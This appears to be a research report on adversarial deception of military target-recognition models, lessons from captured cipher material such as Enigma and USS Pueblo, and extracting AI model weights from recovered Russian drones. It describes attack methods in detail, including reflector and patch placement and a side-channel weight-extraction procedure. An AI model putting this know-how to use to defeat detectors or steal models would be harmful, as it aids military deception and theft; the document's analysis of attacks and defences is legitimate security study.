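The widest gaps in this research come from knowledge of something other than the model. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, sends the radar pulse straight back and shows up as a bright spot. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who places four reflectors, each 30 centimetres across, on or near a military vehicle to make a classifier misidentify it.

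The classifier was wrong 69.1% of the time when the reflectors' positions and angles were computed using the target model, but only 7.4% of the time when the arrangement was random but still had a reflector facing every direction. This 62-point gap is the difference between having a model to test on and having none. A surrogate model sometimes closed the gap. An arrangement designed on AConvNet, a network built for radar images, fooled the general-purpose AlexNet 76.9% of the time, although other surrogates did worse and MobileNetV2 resisted them all.

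The attacker in this simulation used a search program rather than gradients. In each of 60 rounds, the program tried 40 arrangements and built new ones from those that worked best, so the attacker had to run a model but did not need to see inside it. The surrogates were also trained on the same radar images as the targets. A real enemy might struggle to get such data. Lemeire and colleagues note that radar images are expensive to collect and that many operational collections are confidential.

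Knowing the direction from which the radar would look helped even more. When the attacker knew it only to within 45 degrees, a single reflector worked 47.3% of the time. When the attacker knew it exactly, the success rate was as high as 99.2%, but the researchers then tested each arrangement on the same image they had used to design it.

Shrestha and colleagues found the same with roof decals. A single printable decal, designed to work for every vehicle, altitude and position, hid 42% of the vehicles in a sample of 24 images. When they designed a separate decal for each image, without simulating the effects of printing, the decals hid the vehicles in all 24. The attacker had the same model weights in both cases. An enemy can sometimes predict the viewing angle without any access to the model, because satellites follow regular orbits and some drones fly regular routes.

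### A fully informed attacker in the desert

RAND also tested whether an attacker with complete knowledge could make a printed patch that works outdoors (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*). The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, most of them trained further on overhead images. The team computed patches from the detectors' own weights, in most cases over 150,000 steps, and fixed prints up to 4 feet square to the Jeep or laid them along its route.

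The patches worked very well when the team pasted them into image files. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well they find objects and name them correctly. The patches cut the score of a detector trained on drone pictures of a Humvee from 0.71 to 0.02, while a patch of random colours left it at 0.71. They cut the score of a detector trained on aerial photographs of cars from 0.45 to zero, but a random patch of the same size also lowered that score, to 0.27, partly because it covered so much of the picture.

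The effect nearly disappeared outdoors. Zhang and colleagues report that from about 100 feet up, the patches made the detectors identify the Jeep as two objects. Above that height the patches did nothing, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues, however, say they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. They may have applied a stricter standard, since a Jeep detected as two objects is not hidden.

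The team suspects scale was the main cause. In the satellite images used to train one of the detectors, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across. The team printed it at 1.2 metres, about one-fortieth of that. Even in a purely digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect. The team trained only one patch to tolerate changes in size.

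A more careful attacker can do better. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) also assumed full knowledge of the detector, but they varied the size and rotation of their patches during design. They placed a print of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car roof and filmed it from the air. The detector's confidence that an object was present fell to 20–34% of its normal level.

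Distance remains a serious obstacle. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, decals seen from almost directly above hid vehicles from SegFormer-B0 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. The drop begins at about the height where RAND's patches failed, 100 feet (30 metres). When the researchers photographed printed decals on toy vehicles at equivalent distances, none of 21 attempts succeeded, although with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 13%.

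Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy would need patches at least as large as football fields to defeat surveillance from a realistic distance. With the same camera, a 4-foot patch that stops working at 100 feet would have to be 1,000 feet wide to work at 25,000 feet. A surveillance aircraft with a longer lens would capture more detail, so the patch could be smaller. A small drone that dives at a truck comes well within 100 feet, so this RAND result is more reassuring for high-altitude surveillance than for a weapon in its last seconds of flight.

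Hartnett and colleagues at RAND used one desktop computer with one graphics card. They suspect that even far greater resources would not have produced a patch that works in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture. Their test shows that a white-box attack on image files can greatly overstate what an enemy can do with printed patches. It does not show how much knowing the weights helps an attacker outdoors, because the printed patches failed even though the team had the weights.

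### One detection in a hundred frames

Video gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues consider a patch that hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average. They argue that this is enough for a well-designed program to track it.

Suppose a patch hides a vehicle from a detector in 99% of frames, and the detector processes 30 frames per second. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. However, successive frames show the patch from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so if it works in one frame it will probably work in the next. In the extreme case where all 30 frames in each second succeed or fail together, the detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, but in one-second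 bursts that are 100 seconds apart on average. The chance of staying hidden for ten seconds then rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Correlation can also help the defender. Tracking programs often require several detections close together, because a single one could be a false alarm. A burst of 30 detections would meet that requirement, but isolated detections 3.3 seconds apart might not. Correlation helps the attacker most when the vehicle only has to stay hidden briefly.

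An attacker can try to produce long runs of missed detections. *AdvSerial* trained its clothing pattern on sequences of eight frames and penalised a detection more heavily the longer the run of misses it interrupted. Eight frames last about a quarter of a second at RAND's frame rate, so the training does not directly cover the longer gaps that would matter to a tracker.

### Deception without a model

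Some of the most effective deceptions require no weights, surrogate model or gradients. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes one in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detector to recognise people by having Marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the detector and touch it without being noticed, and it missed all eight. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

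The Marines appeared in the training pictures, so they knew what the pictures showed even though they knew nothing about the network's weights. They could guess that a detector trained on walking people might miss someone doing something else.

Russia relied on a guess of this kind when it laid tyres on its bombers. Tyres on the wings alter the outline and surface that a missile relies on when it compares its camera's view with stored pictures of an aircraft. Schuyler Moore confirmed the problem but did not say how often the tyres work.

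In a RAND study of a comparable trick, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images. Its mean average precision was 57 out of 100. When they simulated a reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle, a position anyone could choose without seeing the model, the score fell to 32. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect.

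The team then retrained the detector on images with reflectors at the centre of the vehicles, and its score recovered to 56. Reflectors also attract attention, because bright spots in a radar image usually mean something man-made is there. An analyst may send an aircraft with an ordinary camera to look.

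## What captured cipher machines and codebooks gave away

Declassified archives show what navies lost when an enemy captured their cipher equipment, how long each loss mattered and how long the navy took to notice. The best-documented case is the German navy's Enigma machine in the Second World War.

### How the German navy protected its messages

Each keystroke on an Enigma sent an electric current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three rotors, wheels wired to substitute one letter for another. A reflector sent the current back by a different path, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so the same letter could come out differently each time.

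The daily key told operators which rotors to insert, their order, their ring settings, the plugboard connections and the starting position. The navy issued eight rotors and the army five, as Erskine explains in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, so a naval operator could fill the three slots in 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways, compared with 60 for an army operator. The wiring inside each rotor was part of the machine and did not change with the key.

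The navy also used several books. Operators took the starting position for each message from an indicator book and disguised it with bigram tables, which replaced pairs of letters with other pairs. Before enciphering routine reports, U-boat crews shortened them with two codebooks, one for weather and one for events such as convoy sightings. The shorter transmissions were harder for Allied direction-finding stations to locate.

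Polish codebreakers gave Britain an Enigma and five rotors in August 1939. The British took two more rotors from the crew of U-33 in February 1940 and captured the eighth that August. Hut 8, the naval Enigma section at Bletchley Park, then had the whole machine but still could not read naval messages. To that extent, Enigma met Kerckhoffs's requirement that a system remain secure after the enemy captures it.

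### What each capture supplied

Hut 8 lacked the keys and had almost no cribs, which are guesses at the text of a message. Machines called bombes searched for settings that would turn a crib into the intercepted letters, but one bombe needed almost seven days to test all 336 rotor orders. Erskine's *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (2008) lists captured papers that helped with both problems.

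| Capture | Main items | How long they were useful |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol boat Schiff 26, April 1940 | Settings for two days, plain text for two more | Six days of messages, read weeks later |
| Trawler Krebs, March 1941 | Keys for February | February's messages, and a way to rebuild the bigram tables in force until 15 June |
| Weather ship München, May 1941 | Keys for June, weather codebook | June for the keys, 20 January 1942 for the codebook |
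| U-110, May 1941 | Keys for April and June, indicator book, bigram tables, short-signal book | A month for each set of keys, until 15 June for the tables, until about November for the indicator book |
| Weather ship Lauenburg, June 1941 | Keys for July | July |
| Patrol boat Geier, December 1941 | New indicator book and bigram tables | Until March 1943 for the tables |
| U-559, October 1942 | Second weather codebook, new short-signal book | 10 March 1943 for the weather codebook, at least until the end of June for the other |

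The keys expired soonest of the captured material. With the June and July keys, Hut 8 read the main naval cipher without delay for the first time. The codebreakers learned from those two months of messages what German signals usually contained, and from August they could use that knowledge to break the cipher without captured keys.

The bigram tables let Hut 8 find messages that had started from nearby rotor positions. By comparing these messages statistically, the codebreakers could often work out which rotors were in two of the slots, which cut the 336 possible rotor orders to between 3 and 60. The Germans replaced the tables on 15 June 1941, but Hut 8 held that month's keys and easily reconstructed the new ones. The next replacement, in late November, protected the Germans much better because Hut 8 had no current keys. At one point it needed every bombe at Bletchley to find a single day's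 key, and it could not resume the statistical method until Geier's copies of the tables arrived on 1 January.

U-110 also carried instructions for an emergency key change. A codeword would trigger the change if the enemy might have the keys. The procedure added numbers to the existing settings instead of replacing them. If Hut 8 already had the original settings and knew that the change was in force, it had to test only eight rotor orders and 26 plugboard combinations.

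### The blackout of 1942

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a four-rotor Enigma with a separate cipher, which Bletchley Park called Shark. Hut 8 could not read it for ten and a half months, even though it had worked out the new rotor's wiring by the end of 1941. The bigger problem was the new weather codebook that the German navy had issued on 20 January.

The weather codebook had supplied cribs because shore stations rebroadcast the U-boats' weather observations in a weaker cipher that Bletchley Park could read. With the codebook, Hut 8 could turn an observation back into the exact text the U-boat had enciphered. The new edition ended this supply just as the fourth rotor multiplied the number of settings to search by 26. A search of 60 rotor orders that took 17 hours on the old machine could now take 442 hours.

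Erskine concludes that the British apparently chose not to stage a special capture in 1942. They could still read the main naval cipher, and a raid might have led the Germans to change that one too.

The break came by chance on 30 October, when British warships forced U-559 to the surface in the eastern Mediterranean. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* describes how Anthony Fasson found secret papers in the captain's cabin and passed them up to Tommy Brown, a young canteen worker. Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier went back for equipment, almost certainly a four-rotor Enigma, and drowned when the submarine sank. Hut 8 did not need the machine, but crews had standing orders to make every effort to capture one.

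The papers reached Bletchley Park on 24 November and included the new weather codebook. Hut 8 then discovered that U-boats left the fourth rotor in its neutral position when sending weather reports, which made the new machine behave exactly like the old three-rotor one. On 13 December, Hut 8 reported the positions of more than a dozen U-boats.

The blackout coincided with some of the worst Allied shipping losses of the war. U-boats sank more than 100 ships a month in June, July and August 1942, according to Keegan's *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007). The Germans were also reading the Allied convoy cipher at the time, so the blackout explains only part of the losses.

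Later German changes delayed Hut 8 for much less time. A third weather codebook stopped it from reading the traffic on 10 March 1943, but it was reading it again within nine days by using the short-signal book from U-559 for cribs. A new fourth rotor and reflector, introduced on 1 July, delayed it for less than three weeks. The 1942 change had worked so well because the navy replaced the machine, the cipher and a codebook at nearly the same time.

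### Why the Germans kept trusting Enigma

In late 1939, German army codebreakers found proof, including deciphered German messages, that the Poles had read Enigma before the war. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), they blamed the way operators signalled each message's starting position, changed that procedure in 1940 and added plugboard connections. They thought an attack on the old procedure would take a special machine or a lengthy punched-card operation, and doubted that the Poles had gone so far. By the summer of 1940, Bletchley Park was running its first bombe, a machine built to help break Enigma.

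Officials also failed to share or follow up the evidence. An army officer who disliked the head of the armed forces' cipher service kept the captured Polish documents from him. Two Polish officers later confirmed that their bureau had read Enigma, but could not explain how, and their interrogator did not pursue the details.

The German navy reviewed its cipher security in October 1941 and found no problems, according to a bibliography's summary of Mulligan's *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (1985). In August 1943 an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The naval command left the matter open and preferred to blame radar and treason.

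The most serious alarm came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two supply ships within a month in a remote part of the Indian Ocean. A U-boat commander who saw the second sink radioed that someone had "systematically compromised" the refuelling meetings. Headquarters quickly sent emergency settings based on crew members' names and service numbers. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a US Navy history, notes that these settings would have hindered an enemy who had captured a key list, but not one who was breaking the cipher mathematically. A German investigation then apparently concluded that direction-finding and radio analysis could explain both sinkings.

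That conclusion was wrong but reasonable on the evidence. When American codebreakers reviewed 48 major U-boat meetings, they found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. An enemy with good radar and many aircraft might have found that many without reading any messages. The Allies also prepared a cover story, such as a sighting by a patrol aircraft, before they acted on a decrypted message.

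*Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997), by US Navy captain Smith, adds two reasons the Germans kept trusting Enigma that had nothing to do with the evidence. The naval service that investigated suspected leaks also ran the ciphers, so it had an interest in finding them secure. Introducing a new cipher system for every military user would also have been enormously difficult in wartime. Smith suspects the strongest reason was that the Germans wanted to believe in Enigma.

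The Allies were slow too. The Germans read the Allied convoy cipher, Naval Cipher No. 3, throughout 1942, and by December could read 80% of its messages. American codebreakers strongly suspected this by February 1943, when U-boat groups suddenly moved into position for a successful attack on a convoy. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, from the same US Navy history, dates the proof to mid-May, when the Americans traced information in three decrypted German messages to particular Allied dispatches. A new cipher took effect on 10 June. The Allies could prove the cipher was compromised because they were reading the enemy's messages, which few owners of a secret can do.

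### USS Pueblo and John Walker

North Korea seized the American intelligence ship USS Pueblo on 23 January 1968, with four types of cipher machine aboard. The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines, using hammers and a fire axe in a cramped room. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* found that the North Koreans still captured the chassis and cabinets of three types almost intact. They also took maintenance manuals and interrogated the technicians, which the agency estimated saved them three to six months of analysis.

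NSA had prepared for such a loss. According to its *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, NSA's director told Congress that its engineers assumed an enemy would obtain the machines, and that users changed the settings at least every 24 hours. The day after the seizure, the authorities told users to stop using the main systems whose keys were aboard, and by 1 March they had replaced all the reserve keys. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) puts the threat to future messages from the loss of the machines at "zero".

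Old keys caused more trouble. The Pueblo still had its keys for November and December 1967 aboard when it was captured. It should have destroyed them, and officials assumed it had, but the Post Office had returned the destruction list undelivered. Nobody checked which messages from those months were at risk until the crew came home, eleven months after the capture. By then much of the recorded broadcast traffic no longer existed, and NSA could not assess the damage.

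The 1969 report also warned that knowledge of the machines would greatly help an enemy who obtained keys by "clandestine procurement". The Soviet Union was already obtaining keys this way. USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014) recounts that Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967. According to Station HYPO, in early January 1968 he left keys for the KW-7, one of the Pueblo's machines, at a hiding place in Virginia.

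Crypto Museum considers it logical that the North Koreans passed the KW-7 to the Soviets, and repeats a former KGB general's speculative suggestion that Walker's documents may have prompted the seizure. Having both the machine and its keys was clearly dangerous, because NSA's verdict of "zero" depended on the enemy having no keys, and Walker and his associates kept selling them until the 1980s.

A Soviet defector told the FBI that Walker's information had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith thinks many were months old by the time the KGB read them, so they were probably of little tactical use. In his view, the ring did more damage by teaching the Soviet navy where it lagged and what the next American weapons could do.

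The navy missed the leak for 17 years. Laura Heath, a US Army major, studied why in a thesis whose abstract appears in Whitecaps' *Master's Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005). She found that the audits could not, even in theory, detect illicit copying. When a spy photocopies a key list, the original is still in the safe and an inspector finds nothing missing. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, noticed from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have known, but he had no proof. Investigators of suspected leaks usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Walker's ex-wife eventually told the FBI. Smith points out that new cipher systems would not have helped, because the ring would have sold those too.

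### The EP-3 in China

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which then landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. *EP-3E Collision* (2001), a joint NSA and US Navy assessment that leaked years later, makes an unusually direct comparison between two kinds of secret on board.

Damage to American ciphers was low because the crew threw most of the keys out of the aircraft, and within 15 hours of the landing the authorities had replaced every key except the worldwide one for GPS. The equipment for intercepting and analysing Chinese signals had no such protection, because its owners had assumed a crew would destroy it before an enemy could get it. Much of its value was in software, which the crew had no quick way to destroy. The assessors rated the potential damage to tactical intelligence-gathering as medium, meaning significant but recoverable with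 concerted effort.

The assessors concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and blamed poor training for their failure to do so. They also found that nobody had kept an inventory detailed enough to show reliably what was on the computers. By July they had detected no change in Chinese communications, which was mildly reassuring, although an enemy who has learned something useful may hide it.

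### What carries over to weapons

A target recogniser's weights are more like the EP-3's analysis software than its cipher keys, because they are built into the equipment and their owner cannot replace them in 15 hours. Designers should therefore assume that an enemy will eventually recover a weapon with its model intact. The crews of the Pueblo and the EP-3 had people, tools and some time, but still failed to destroy important material. An automatic mechanism for destroying the model might do better, but it would have to work after a crash.

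An outdated recogniser is more useful to an enemy than an expired cipher key. The expired keys captured on the Pueblo could open only messages from past months. An enemy can use an old recogniser as a surrogate for its replacement because the two only need to be similar, whereas an almost correct cipher key usually produces gibberish. An army therefore gains more from removing old models from its drones than from destroying expired keys.

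The analogy is weakest on how much the enemy can observe. Navies broadcast all day, and Hut 8's statistical method worked best with 400 messages a day. Against the four-rotor machine it would have needed about 7,800 a day, more than any of those ciphers ever carried. An enemy may see a weapon's recogniser act only a few times a month, which helps protect a model they have not captured. But a captured recogniser, unlike a captured Enigma, works without a key.

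Stolen weights also differ from stolen cipher keys because they help an enemy only in future operations. The Soviets could record American messages and decipher them once Walker's keys arrived, but an enemy can't use stolen weights to hide a truck from a drone that flew over last month. If the owner replaces a stolen model before the enemy uses it, the theft may do little harm.

That requires the owner to notice, which is easier in one way than it was for the German navy. A truck that relies on a computed pattern has to carry it where cameras can see it, whereas codebreaking leaves no mark on the message. But the recogniser does not flag the trucks it misses, so someone has to review footage in which it found nothing. Jamming, bad weather and pilot error can also explain a missed truck, much as the German navy could blame radar for a lost U-boat. The German experience suggests that people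 who did not build the recogniser should review the footage.

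## Reading AI models from recovered drones and missiles

In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators examined several Russian Molniya drones that had struck the city of Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. These carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but had no antenna for contact with an operator. One exploded near a petrol station on 6 July and killed three people.

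The New York Times reported the findings in August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, the computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said experts had viewed the terrain images on it, which the drone could use to stay on course, and examined code showing what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack. The investigators believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks a target by itself, perhaps a propane tank.

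These findings depend on statements by Ukrainian officials and experts. However, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin. The summaries differ on whether the computer the experts read came from the drone that killed the three people or from another one.

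### What investigators have published

Ukraine had already found the same Nvidia module in other Russian weapons. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that the Molniya differs because its code was readable, while a chip alone proves only that the hardware was there.

*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists what Ukraine's defence intelligence agency found inside the V2U, an attack drone that Russia was using near Sumy in 2025: a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a solid-state drive, a single GPS module and a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. The agency stated that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, and assumed that it navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground. The published findings cover parts and suppliers but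 do not describe any files on the drive.

The evidence on the S-71M Monochrome, an air-launched cruise missile, is even weaker. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported in August that specialists had found a Jetson Orin in the missile, but said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) also reports that a version of the Shahed-136 drone found in June 2025 had a camera and the same module.

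A wreck's hardware can also suggest that it contains no model worth stealing. The Washington think tank CSIS (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists examined Russia's Orion, a large surveillance and strike drone. They found that it relied heavily on commercial American components and lacked the advanced computing that on-board recognition typically needs. The manufacturer has advertised AI that helps the operator at a ground workstation. If the Orion uses a recognition model at all, the model is probably on that workstation.

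Ukrainian specialists probably read more drone software than they announce. In June 2026, Матюшенко's *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА* described a hidden electronic-warfare workshop where specialists almost constantly analyse the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones.

None of these public accounts says that Ukraine extracted the Molniya's weights, ran its model or built a countermeasure from it. The weights were very likely on the drone's computer, since a drone without an antenna has to carry its whole model. Experts who could read the code could probably have copied the weights too. If they did, Ukraine would have good reason to keep it secret, as the Allies did with their success against Enigma.

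### From a wreck to a working attack

An enemy who recovers a drone has to get through four stages before the model does any harm to its owner.

| Stage | What the enemy has | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact wreck | A computer whose chips survived | Explosion, fire, self-erasure, or a model kept on the ground |
| Readable storage | The files on the drive | Encryption with a key that is not in the wreck |
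| Usable model | The weights, or a copy that accepts new images | Locked-down software, isolated hardware, shielding |
| Working attack | A pattern or disguise that fools drones still in service | Distance, poor printing, other sensors, a changed model |

The Molniya recoveries reached the second stage on the public evidence, and the published V2U and S-71M findings reach only the first.

### The intact wreck

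An attack drone's warhead usually destroys the computer along with the target, but some of the Molniyas failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Any separate device for erasing the model therefore has to work even when the fuse fails. It needs its own power supply and its own way to detect a crash, or the fault that kept the warhead from detonating may also keep the device from erasing the model.

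Self-erasure is quicker if the drive is encrypted, because the device only has to destroy the key, a few dozen bytes long, to make the files unreadable. The main drawback is that a hard turn or a near miss could trigger the erasure by mistake, and the drone would lose its recogniser in flight. Designers can make the trigger less sensitive, but it will then miss more gentle landings, which leave the most intact wrecks.

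Keeping the model on the ground, as the Orion's maker may have done, prevents an enemy from recovering it from a downed drone. But the drone then needs a radio link to send video, and an enemy can jam that link. Russia's drones without antennas have no such link to jam, but each one carries a copy of the model into enemy territory.

### Readable storage

Encrypting a drive takes very little computing. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026), a study of how to protect models on small devices, timed the standard AES cipher on several computers. A Jetson AGX Orin took 12.1 nanoseconds for each 64 bytes. EfficientNetB0, a typical small image network, has 5.3 million weights and fills about 10.6 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The Orin would decrypt it in about 2 milliseconds at that speed, and a gigabyte of terrain images in about a fifth of a second. The drone would do this once, before take-off.

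The difficulty is where to put the key. If the key is on the same drive as the files, an investigator can find it. If the manufacturer burns it into the processor, an investigator who removes the drive gets only encrypted files, but the original computer will still decrypt the model every time it starts. The ground crew can instead load the key before launch into memory that loses its contents without power. A wreck with a dead battery would then contain only encrypted files. This protection is weaker if the enemy reaches the drone while it is still switched on, because cooling the memory chips can preserve their contents for a while after the power is cut.

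The third option comes closest to Kerckhoffs's requirement, because the secret stays safe even if the enemy captures the machine. But front-line units then have to receive, load and protect keys, a task that went wrong on the Pueblo. This burden may be why Russia left the Molniya's computer unencrypted, though nobody has reported the reason. Another possible explanation is that the drones were still being tested, and developers who are still changing the software may prefer easy access to it.

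### Running the enemy's model

Once an enemy can read the files, it still has to run the model. Nvidia's TensorRT software, which developers use to speed up networks on Nvidia hardware, packs the weights and the instructions for each layer into a single file. The enemy can generally run this file on another module of the same type, which is sold openly. Computing gradients takes more work, because the enemy first has to reconstruct the layers in a form that training software can handle. But the enemy may not need gradients. The search program in the radar-reflector study needed only a running copy of the model.

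Dmitry Kuzyakin, the Russian designer who had dismissed the "smart AI" of Ukraine's Hornet drone in October, says he has reached this stage with it. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026), a December report on a Russian state news site, describes his claim that his engineers opened the drone's "brains" and ran them through simulated flights until they understood how the drone worked. In the simulations, he said, the "brains" carried out missions and detected and destroyed targets. He also said this gave the engineers access to protocols and data libraries used by the Ukrainian army.

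If that is true, Russia can test any disguise on the Hornet's recogniser in private. The only evidence is Kuzyakin's word, and he benefits from appearing to have beaten the drone. He did not mention extracting weights or designing a pattern. A system that finds targets in a simulator must contain some kind of recogniser, though it may be simpler than its reputation suggests.

### Reading weights from memory

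Encrypted storage protects the model only while the computer is off, because the computer has to decrypt the weights into its working memory to use them. On a Jetson, the main processor and the graphics processor share that memory, so software on one can read what the other is using.

Naskar tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older module in the same product family as the Orin. He loaded three standard networks, two for images and one for text, and used a second program to read their weights from the shared memory. He recovered every byte of all three. The second program exploited no software flaw, but it needed root access (full administrative control of the running device).

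Getting root access is fairly easy if the owner left the computer's standard settings in place, but difficult if the owner locked it to start only approved software. The experiment therefore shows what an enemy can do after taking control of a working device, and a burnt computer would be of little use to them.

Ordinary memory encryption protects against someone who probes or removes the memory chips, but it does not block this route, because the computer still decrypts the data for software with permission to read it. Naskar also calculates that encrypting memory in pages of 4,096 bytes would make the computer fetch up to 32 times as much data as it needs, although the memory encryption in common AMD and Intel processors uses much smaller blocks and avoids this extra work. Setting aside a protected region that other software cannot read does block this route, but it leaves less memory for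 everything else. For example, a 2-gigabyte region on an 8-gigabyte device leaves 6 gigabytes for other uses.

Naskar proposes a circuit that would decrypt 64 bytes at a time and pass the result straight into the accelerator, where the main processor cannot read it. He projects that it would keep 98.4% of the maximum memory speed, but that figure comes from a model because nobody has made the chip. The analysis leaves out attackers who measure a device's physical emissions.

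### Reading weights from electromagnetic emissions

A processor gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it handles, and this side channel can reveal what it is processing. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover model weights from two Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The attack is meant for devices that an intruder can't break into through software.

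It works because a processor cannot do all of a layer's arithmetic at once. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products in steps:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is an input that the attacker knows, w_j is the unknown weight and s_j is the running total. The attacker tries every plausible value of w_j and calculates the total that each would produce. Different totals have different patterns of ones and zeros, which should give slightly different signals. The attacker compares the predicted signals with recordings of the device as it processes many inputs, and the correct value of w_j gives the best match. The attacker then uses that weight to calculate the total needed to find the next weight.

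A graphics processor runs many calculations at the same time, so each recording is very noisy. Horvath and colleagues needed up to 20 million recordings for the Jetson Nano, which took ten days to collect, and up to 3 million for the Orin Nano, which took one day. Aligning the recordings took another one to two days. After that, they could extract one weight every six minutes on the Jetson Nano, which stored each weight in 16 bits, and one every five minutes on the Orin Nano, which used 8 bits.

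The extraction step is easy to divide among computers because they can all work from the same recordings. The table's figures come from applying the published rates to whole networks, on the assumption that the work divides perfectly.

| Network and rate | One weight at a time | 100 in parallel | 1,000 in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million weights, 5 minutes each | 9.5 years | 35 days | 3.5 days |
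| 1 million weights, 6 minutes each | 11.4 years | 42 days | 4.2 days |
| 5.3 million weights (EfficientNetB0), 6 minutes each | 60 years | 221 days | 22 days |

A lone researcher would never finish, but a state with a thousand suitable processors could extract a million weights in less than a week, not counting the time needed to make and align the recordings. If the model were stored unencrypted, copying the file would take seconds at most.

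These figures go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 values from the Jetson Nano, about 0.2% of EfficientNetB0, and 316 from the Orin Nano. They judged that extracting the complete model would take more computing resources than they had, but no more than a state or a wealthy company has.

The six-minute rate for 16-bit weights is safer to extend to deeper layers than the five-minute rate for 8-bit weights. Horvath and colleagues expect deeper layers with 16-bit weights to need no more recordings than the first two. With 8-bit weights, the processor combines four products in one step in the deeper layers, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The researchers avoided this in a small single-layer network by choosing inputs that isolated one weight at a time, but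 they had not yet shown that this works deep inside a larger network. The five-minute rate may therefore be far too optimistic for most of a network on an Orin, the module family used in the Russian weapons.

The attack also requires a computer that still runs, an identical one to practise on, and knowledge of the architecture. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, shows one way to identify the architecture. The group ran 15 well-known networks on a Jetson Nano and trained a classifier to tell them apart by their emissions. The classifier needs only one recording of the target, but it can only choose among those 15 networks, so it would not identify a design that the army had made itself.

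An enemy might decide that extracting the weights isn't worth the effort. In RAND's experiment, having the weights added little for an attacker who already knew the architecture and the training data. If the model recognises trucks in ordinary photographs, it could be easier to identify the architecture and train a surrogate. Spending months on extraction makes more sense when the enemy cannot imitate the training data, such as confidential radar images.

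To make the emissions harder to use, Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the device, adding electrical noise, randomizing the order of the multiplications, or mixing random numbers into the calculation. Changes to the calculation slow the network down. Nvidia advised preventing physical access, but an army cannot do that once a drone has come down on the other side of the front.

### Trusted execution environments

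A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor with protected memory that the rest of the computer cannot read, even if an intruder has root access. Running the whole model inside one would defeat Naskar's memory attack, but these environments are usually small and cannot use the graphics processor, so large networks run very slowly in them.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the delay by using the environment to scramble the weights. The graphics processor then does the heavy arithmetic on scrambled numbers, while the environment only disguises each input and restores each result. Networks ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than without protection, but 8 to 9 times faster than entirely inside the environment. These figures imply that running a network entirely inside the environment makes it roughly 22 to 43 times slower. An earlier method, Slalom, slowed one common image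 network by a factor of 14.

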